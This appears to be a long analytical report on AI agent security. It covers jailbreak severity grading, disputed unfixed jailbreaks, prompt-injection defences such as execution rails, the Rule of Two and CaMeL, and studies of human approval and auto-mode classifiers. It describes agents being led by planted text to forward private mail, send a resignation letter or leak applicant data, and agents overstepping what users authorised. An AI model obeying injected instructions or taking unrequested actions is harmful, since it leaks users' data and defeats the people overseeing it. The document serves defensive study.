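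Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (the plain-language list of what to allow and block) and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version, announced on 7 August, sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Most of the reduction should come from everyday health questions and questions from students.

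Fable 5 still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gain much less. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable than Fable 5 in biology. This fallback should therefore withhold important capabilities, unlike the one in the Amazon case.

A developer can reduce false positives by teaching a classifier to make finer distinctions or by making it less strict. Anthropic describes the first, and it may well be right, since a classifier that blocks nearly everything can be improved a lot at little risk. But Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It gives no miss rate for either version and no results against adaptive attackers. The 85% figure shows that the model became more useful, but not whether it also became easier to misuse.

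### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calls the published version an early draft.

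A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the score on the first axis, capability gain, is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader can raise the provisional level but never lower it. The grader might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software.

The table applies the four axes to Amazon's bypass, using Anthropic's test results and Moussouris's description.

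| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have | None shown, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several flaws, and one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | Simple requests, but several manual steps afterwards |
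| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | Very high, because the press described it within days |

On this evidence, capability gain is zero, so the other three rows don't count and the bypass is CJS-0. A grader who gave even a small score for the exploit demonstration would have to count them, and the high score for discoverability could then raise the total. Moussouris's view that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour might also justify a higher level. The result depends heavily on whether capability gain is zero or slightly above it, which the two sides disputed in June. A shared scale would have made that disagreement easier to see, but someone both sides trusted would still have had to measure the gain.

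Anthropic illustrates how the baseline changes over time with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would be severe. Today, every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

This makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it would achieve little if attackers could use another. It works less well for judging the total danger. If five companies released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could grade its own jailbreaks at zero because the other four models were available, even though the industry as a whole had become more dangerous.

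The discoverability axis has a similar weakness. A technique can score zero because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. But the specialists who can find such a technique may include the attackers a developer should worry about most, and nobody can be sure they haven't already found it. Because the scores are added together, a modest but widely known trick can also offset a low score on one axis with a high score on another. The rule that graders can only raise a level helps with some of these cases, but it doesn't stop a developer from scoring its own product too leniently.

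### Claims of jailbreaks that still work

Later in the year, a security researcher claimed that Anthropic had left a known jailbreak unfixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays his account from IEEE Spectrum. In July, he and colleagues at CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". In December, he said that one of them, called Inception, still worked with exactly the same prompts, and that the company hadn't answered his reports.

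A CERT/CC notice supports part of this by listing Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek among the services that Inception affected. The notice isn't fully independent, because the researcher worked with people at CERT, and it covers only the original finding. The only evidence in the iGuRu.gr article that the jailbreak still worked in December is the researcher's own statement. The article mentions no response from Anthropic other than the "resolved" label.

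Inception is "universal" in the sense that almost the same wording works on many companies' models, according to CERT/CC. Anthropic's testers look for a jailbreak that unlocks most harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks. CERT/CC's finding doesn't show that Inception does this, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's statement on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The harmful answers that iGuRu.gr lists include instructions for petrol bombs and illegal drugs, which are outside the weapons and cyber categories that Anthropic's special classifiers cover. Success on those topics would mostly show a weakness in the model's refusal training. Advice on enriching uranium, which is also on the list, would be more worrying, but the article doesn't make clear whether Claude was one of the models that gave it.

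If the December claim is true, it still counts against Anthropic's handling of reports, because a fix has failed if the original prompts still work.

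## Which controls still hold when an agent has been deceived?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from data. Two weeks after his article, in December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely to ever be fully "solved".

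OpenAI mainly tries to keep making attacks harder. It trained a model to search for injections that work on the agent in its Atlas browser, and it retrains the agent on the results. David C focuses more on what happens after an attack succeeds. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that it can be fixed in a language model. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model has, and to limit the damage with safeguards that contain no language model.

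There is good reason to plan for attacks that succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but a limit outside the model works the same way however often the model is deceived.

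Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise her unread messages, and one message from a stranger contains instructions to forward her private mail to an outside address. If the assistant tries to follow them, the software around the model determines whether any mail leaves.

### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. To summarise unread messages, the assistant needs to read them, but it doesn't need to send anything or open older mail. If its only tool is for reading unread messages, the attack fails because the assistant can't forward anything.

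David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. Narisetty and colleagues trace similar ideas to Biba's integrity model, a classic of computer security, in which a program that has read untrusted data can no longer authorise trusted actions.

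Passwords and access rights don't provide this protection by themselves. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. When the assistant logs in as the user, its requests to the mail server look like ordinary requests from her. The developer therefore has to set limits for each task as well as for the account. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to stay logged out of sites the task doesn't need and to avoid open-ended requests about email.

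A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. If the assistant's sandbox can connect only to the mail server, the assistant can't upload the mailbox to the attacker's website. But it can still forward emails to the attacker, because forwarding uses the connection the sandbox allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that in any sandbox that allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make an agent send private data in a plausible email.

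Blocking outgoing mail would stop the attack, and an assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any. An assistant that also answers mail needs a control that can distinguish the reply its user wants from the message an attacker wants.

### Checking each action against fixed rules

The term "execution rail" comes from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for putting checks around language models. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* defines execution rails as checks on tool calls, their arguments and their results. The library also has rails for the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of a conversation and the model's output. NVIDIA's table of uses lists execution rails as the only type for agent security.

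In the example, the assistant requests a call to the email tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the private mail as the content. An execution rail could check the request like this:

1. *The tool.* The user asked for a summary, and summaries don't involve sending mail, so the rail rejects the call.
2. *The arguments.* If she had asked for a reply to a supplier, sending would be allowed, but only one message with no attachments.
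3. *The recipient.* The reply may go only to the address the supplier wrote from, so the rail rejects the attacker's address.

The checks compare exact values, so the wording of an attacker's message can't change the result. The attacker would have to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or a way to bypass the checks.

Narisetty and colleagues compare such systems with a reference monitor, a long-established idea in computer security. A reference monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Checking every action is hard because a rule for the email tool doesn't cover a calendar invitation with private text in its description, or a file shared with an outsider. One solution is to put the rails at a point that every tool call must pass through. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a gateway that applies rails to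 agents' tool calls, so developers define the rails only once.

The rules must also fit the task. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed instructions in a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A rule allowing mail to anyone inside the company would have let the letter through, but a rule allowing only an out-of-office reply would have stopped it.

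David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so logging failed tool calls, including rejected ones, may also help defenders detect an attack early.

### When the rail is another classifier

The term "execution rail" describes where a check takes place, not how it decides. A developer can build one from fixed rules or from another model. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* shows that an input rail may call a language model, and an execution rail could do the same.

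If the rail uses a model to judge whether forwarding the mail fits the user's wishes, the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one. That may be harder, but the rail is then a guardrail classifier with its own rates of missed attacks and false positives, not a hard control. Claude Code's auto mode, the target of Rehberger's attack, is an example of such a rail.

Some systems combine rules and models. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven defences that act outside the main model, including RTBAS and Progent. RTBAS tracks where data comes from but partly relies on a language model to screen it. Progent checks every tool call against rules written by a language model. The check is a hard control only in the sense that the same call and rules always produce the same result. The model may have written bad rules, and if it revises them after reading untrusted text, an attacker can try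 to influence the revision.

Some checks are much easier to turn into fixed rules than others. Software can compare a recipient with a list, but it can't look up whether a paragraph is confidential. A model could judge the paragraph, though it could make mistakes. Otherwise the software has to track where the paragraph came from.

### The Rule of Two

Developers can also prevent the most dangerous combinations of access before they write detailed rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

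- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The forwarding attack needs all three properties, because the assistant must read the stranger's message, have access to private mail and be able to send it. Meta works through a nearly identical attack and shows that removing any one property stops it. The table lists some risks that remain in each case.

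| Property removed | How the email assistant changes | Effect on the attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders | The stranger's text never reaches the model | A trusted sender may pass the text on without noticing it |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without the real mailbox | It has nothing private to forward | The assistant can't do most of its job |
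| Outward action | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | The software rejects the outside address | Colleagues may receive misleading messages |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that may send mail freely within its own organisation. This limit keeps private data from leaving, but an attacker could still use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a security alert.

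Meta allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities during a session if the change can't complete the attack. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because text from the web may still be in the model's context.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The company is also researching whether other agents could supervise. Using agents this way would replace a firm limit with a model's judgement in the cases where an injection can do the most damage.

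### Two ways to protect the agent's decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that have to read untrusted text. Two of them, plan-then-execute and dual LLM, protect the agent's choice of actions in different ways.

In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to answer a supplier's question about a delivery, it might plan to read the message, search for the order and send a reply. Because the plan is already set, text in the message can't add a step that forwards private mail. But the model still reads the message while carrying out the plan, so an injection can change what it searches for or writes.

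In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as REPLY. The privileged model can then have the software send REPLY to the supplier without seeing what it contains.

Plan-then-execute controls when the agent makes its decisions. Dual LLM instead hides the attacker's text from the privileged model, which makes the decisions, so that model can choose one action at a time without having to plan them all in advance. But this design needs extra software to store and pass on values that the privileged model can't read.

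Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect neither design to make an email assistant much less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. With either design, though, if a stranger's text reaches the model that drafts the reply, private information may end up in a message that the user did ask for. Neither design checks whether the recipient has a right to read the content.

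### How CaMeL follows the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two approaches and adds that check. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise her messages about a project and send the summary to her colleague Ben. A simplified version of the process has five steps:

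1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that searches for the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to Ben.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It searches the mailbox and stores the messages, including the stranger's, where the planning model can't see them.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so the stranger's text can spoil the summary but can't make this model forward anything.
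4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Values made from other values inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a security policy. The policy might allow an email only if the recipient has permission to read everything that went into it.

The labels let a fixed rule protect confidential text without any model having to judge the text. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, a summary s made from messages a and b gets

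R(s) = R(a) ∩ R(b),

which means that only people who may read both messages may read the summary. Suppose the user, Ben and Julie may read the first message, but only the user and Julie may read the second. The interpreter won't send the summary to Ben, even though Ben is a trusted colleague and the user named him. A rail with a simple list of approved recipients would have sent it.

The policy matters even more when an argument comes from untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the new project manager, it may have to find the address in her mail, where the stranger's message could supply a false one. The program would still do only what the planning model wrote, which is to find an address and send the summary there. The check on the recipient's permissions stops the summary from being sent to the false address.

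### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions from a plan based on trusted information (control-flow integrity) and that every tool call obeys the security policy. Without a policy, only the first guarantee holds, so an attacker can't add a new action but may still influence the content or recipient of a planned one.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In their tests, no injections of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *AgentDojo* describes the benchmark as having 97 tasks and 629 security test cases.

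The guarantee depends on the labels being right. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it can't help if she copies the stranger's text into the request. The interpreter can also attach the wrong label, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the stranger's message contains a question. If there's no question, the program skips the line that changes the value. The value may then keep its trusted label, even though it depends on what the stranger wrote.

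Information can also escape through retries. CaMeL's original version tried again after some failures, and an observer might learn something private from which attempts had failed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove where information can go, and recommends a simpler language made for security. Flaws like these are easier to repair than a model's inability to separate instructions from data, but until someone repairs them, the software may not provide all the protections in the design.

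### Several protected agents can still be unsafe together

Many companies now divide work among several agents, which creates a security gap that CaMeL wasn't designed to close. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each of three agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' information. An instruction planted in the database caused the messaging agent to also email the information to an outsider.

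The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then included it in a request to the third agent, which treats anything the coordinator sends as a trusted request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system of this kind with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data has such a gap. They assume only that agents can return what they read and use it in later requests.

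Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. Labels stay attached to data as it moves between agents, so a security policy can apply to the whole system.

The table shows attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo that divides each scenario's tools among several agents. Each rate is based on 949 attacks.

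| Main model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all of these attacks, and every attack that still succeeded used the gap between agents. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any help, so they can't show how much CaMeL adds to the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general robustness, since attacks had succeeded against every leading model tested in a large competition.

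The drop in completed tasks was larger than in the earlier AgentDojo results. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models, but these differences are too small to measure reliably with so few tasks.

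Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can search again when the first result is useless, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes a second search. The stronger models had smaller losses, which suggests that better planning helps.

### Agents that click instead of calling named tools

Planning in advance is harder still when an agent works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents. The planning model has to prepare for whatever may appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches (points where the program chooses between alternatives), compared with about 5 and 4 in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo.

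The adapted agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. This shows that the approach can work, but few people would accept such a loss of performance outside high-risk uses.

The fixed program still prevented injected instructions from adding actions. But an attacker who can mislead the model that reads the screen may be able to influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In the email example, the program might open a message if it comes from the project manager and skip it otherwise. A convincing fake could make the program open the wrong message while still following its plan.

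More branches give the attacker more opportunities, and a security policy helps less here. A request to send an email has a recipient and content that software can check. A click has only a position on the screen, and the same click could open a message or delete it. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and designed attacks that exposed the limits of both. They conclude that any defence against branch steering on a screen will be probabilistic. An agent that calls named tools can therefore have firmer limits than one that uses the same website by clicking.

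### Few adaptive attackers have tried these defences

Fixed rules and separated models avoid the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in twelve defences, but they have been tested much less against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most published results for these systems come from static tests, as the early results for detectors did. Progent's designers, for example, reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also tried some adaptive attacks, but the field has no standard adaptive test.

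Narisetty and colleagues then attacked Progent themselves, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Over three runs, Progent lowered the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the adaptive attack may have been weak, since it did no better than the ordinary ones. The researchers used a single handwritten template with no automated search, and say they have not tested stronger attacks.

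A fixed rule still deserves more confidence than a detector, because people can read the rule and work out which actions it allows, which nobody can do for a neural network. A test against adaptive attackers should therefore focus on what the rules leave open: tools that bypass the check, wrong labels, and allowed actions that are harmful in combination.

### The objection that somebody has to write the rules

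A company that installs CaMeL still has to decide who may read each piece of data and which tools may use it. The office scenario in AgentDojo has 24 tools for email, calendars and files, and a large company's systems have many more. Rules that are too strict interrupt ordinary work, and employees may then ask for exceptions until little protection remains.

The 2026 tests don't show how serious this problem is. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies because any particular choice of rules would have been arbitrary, and Foerster and colleagues also left them out. Their results show that a fixed plan can keep attackers from adding actions, but they don't show that an organisation can write and maintain good rules about its data.

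A few defaults could provide much of the protection. For the email assistant, a developer could forbid messages to any new outside address unless the user typed it herself. That rule stops the forwarding attack without requiring judgement about individual messages. The default for missing labels matters too. FIDES, a deployed system, treats unlabelled data as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues, so a forgotten label creates a weakness that may go unnoticed. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would block some harmless work, but people would notice the mistake and could correct it.

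### Flexible tasks need broad permissions

The problem is harder when a user asks the assistant to deal with her inbox while she is away. The right actions depend on what people write, so the assistant can't make a useful plan from her request alone. It would need to read untrusted mail, use private information and send replies, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two prohibits without supervision. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be difficult to fit into the rule. OpenAI, whose browser agent is meant to handle almost anything a user could do online, calls deterministic guarantees "challenging".

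Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. In the inbox example, a quarantined model could sort each message into one of a few categories, such as "appointment change", "invoice" or "other". Ordinary software would then follow a fixed procedure for each category. Someone who asks to move a meeting could move only their own. The stranger's request to forward private mail would fall under "other" and wait for the user's return.

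This assistant would do less than a human secretary, and the quarantined model would sometimes sort messages wrongly. A stranger could also deceive that model, but could only get it to start a procedure that the developer had already judged safe for any sender. Whether the added safety is worth these limits depends on how much the user gains from tasks that don't fit a category. She can do those tasks herself or use a more flexible assistant with no access to private mail.

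### The summary can still mislead its reader

Even if an assistant can't send anything, an attacker can still act through what the user reads. The stranger's text might add a false notice to the summary that her accountant has changed address and needs her tax documents today. The plan allows the assistant to show her a summary, so neither an execution rail nor CaMeL would stop this. Meta likewise says that following the Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

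Labels can help a little. Because CaMeL records where each value came from, an email program could show that the notice was based on a message from an unknown sender. Ordinary software can also remove links so the user can't open a harmful page with one click. Neither measure shows whether the notice is true. If she believes it, she may forward the documents from her own account, where the assistant's restrictions don't apply.

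## How much protection does human approval add?

Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for agents with the most dangerous combination of access. This usually means a person approves each risky action before the agent carries it out.

Software can fully enforce the pause for approval. If it holds every outgoing message until the user clicks "approve", nothing the model writes can send one without that click. The protection then depends on whether the user notices a bad request. Approval matters most before actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a database or releasing a password. For most other actions, someone can check the result afterwards.

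### What the approver has to see

To judge a request, a person needs to know what the software is about to do, who will receive the result, which data it contains, and whether the request came from the user or from something the model read. A deceived model may describe these details wrongly, so the software should take them from the tool call and its own records. It should also ask for approval again if any of them change after the person approves.

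An approver can miss the problem even when the next action is described exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the approver can only spot the problem by knowing what went into the file.

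The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
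| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version added a sentence connecting those facts, for example by saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This sentence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the estimated difference from the full log ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

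Programming agents make approval harder because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. A command to delete old build files might delete the source code if the project's configuration file is wrong or malicious. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in a restorable sandbox, then showed the approver what had changed. Their approver was a language model, but people who see only the command lack the same information.

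The test paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that used identical commands. When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. When it also saw the command's effects in a trial run, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects instead also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could write a program that runs harmlessly in the trial and does damage later.

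Attackers can also try to deceive the approver through the agent, and *Are You Sure?* (2026) found widespread susceptibility to this among 303 people.

### How often people click through

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* warned of "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

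These rates don't prove that people were careless, because if 1 request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But they may have rejected some plans just because they preferred another approach.

A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

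The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also used the study to justify a new product default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

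People did much better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 32% let it buy a lounge pass.

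Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, the sessions were short, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests harmful and got much higher refusal rates than Anthropic. A person who has just refused one request probably reads the next more carefully, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous one. Laboratory studies with many bad requests therefore probably overstate how well human approval works in daily use.

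Researchers had seen similar behaviour long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that a browser warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design. The second result is more encouraging, because developers can change the design.

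Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

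### Two hundred prompts a day, or five

An invented example shows how much the number of prompts matters. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 200, is harmful. She catches 17% of harmful requests in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's study. Her average chance of catching the harmful request is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

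Now suppose she gets only 5 prompts a day, and one is still harmful. If the only change is that she is less tired, she catches it 17% of the time. But she also has more time for each prompt. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, 200 prompts would take almost two hours and 5 would take less than three minutes. The 60% in the table assumes she uses the extra time well.

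| Prompts a day | Chance of stopping the harmful request | Harmful actions carried out in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200, with attention falling during the day | 8% | 92 |
| 5, with the attention she gives early prompts | 17% | 83 |
| 5, with careful review | 60% | 40 |
| 5, with careful review, but the harmful request is missing from the five half the time | 30% | 70 |

Showing her fewer prompts helps only a little unless she also reads them more carefully. Something also has to choose the five she reviews, and any harmful request it leaves out goes ahead without her seeing it. Even so, five careful reviews are better than 200 tired ones as long as the selection includes the harmful request more than about 13% of the time, since 0.13 × 60% is about 8%. A developer who really would review all 200 carefully is better off without the selection.

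### How to ask less often

One way to decide which actions need human approval is to sort them by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that always blocks some actions, always allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Fixed rules can do part of this sorting. Software can easily recognise a payment above $500, but it has more difficulty telling whether a command will destroy valuable work.

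A sandbox removes many routine permission prompts because the agent can work freely inside it but can reach little outside it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which allows changes within the project folder and denies network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84%. That would reduce the 200 prompts in the example to 32. Most of the rest would concern steps outside the sandbox, which are more likely to deserve attention.

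Users can also set rules in advance, but Yan found that this didn't work well. Participants in one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask", which only postpones the decision, for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds requests that came back to them. This group blocked about 40% of the assistant's unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed each action individually. Its members still reported feeling about as much in control as the others.

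A person who approves a whole plan makes one decision instead of dozens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a programming agent that asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. Approving the plan protects against later injections only if software holds the agent to it, as CaMeL does.

For the most serious actions, a company can require two people to approve. If each independently catches 60% of harmful requests, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. If each catches only 8%, together they catch about 15%, so a second tired reviewer adds little. The benefit is smaller than calculated here when both see the same misleading prompt, or when the second assumes that the first has checked. The second reviewer helps more if they get few requests and look at the original records.

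A delay can make an action reversible for a while. Mail software can hold a message for ten minutes, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the approval request with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Delays don't help once data has left the system. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which lets an agent see and undo its changes to files after each command. On one benchmark, it left harm in 21.2% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all. They say this is because nobody can recall a password once an agent has sent it.

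### A classifier in place of the approver

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project run without a check. A classifier checks shell commands and other actions in two stages. The fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions.

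Anthropic's engineering post reports that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

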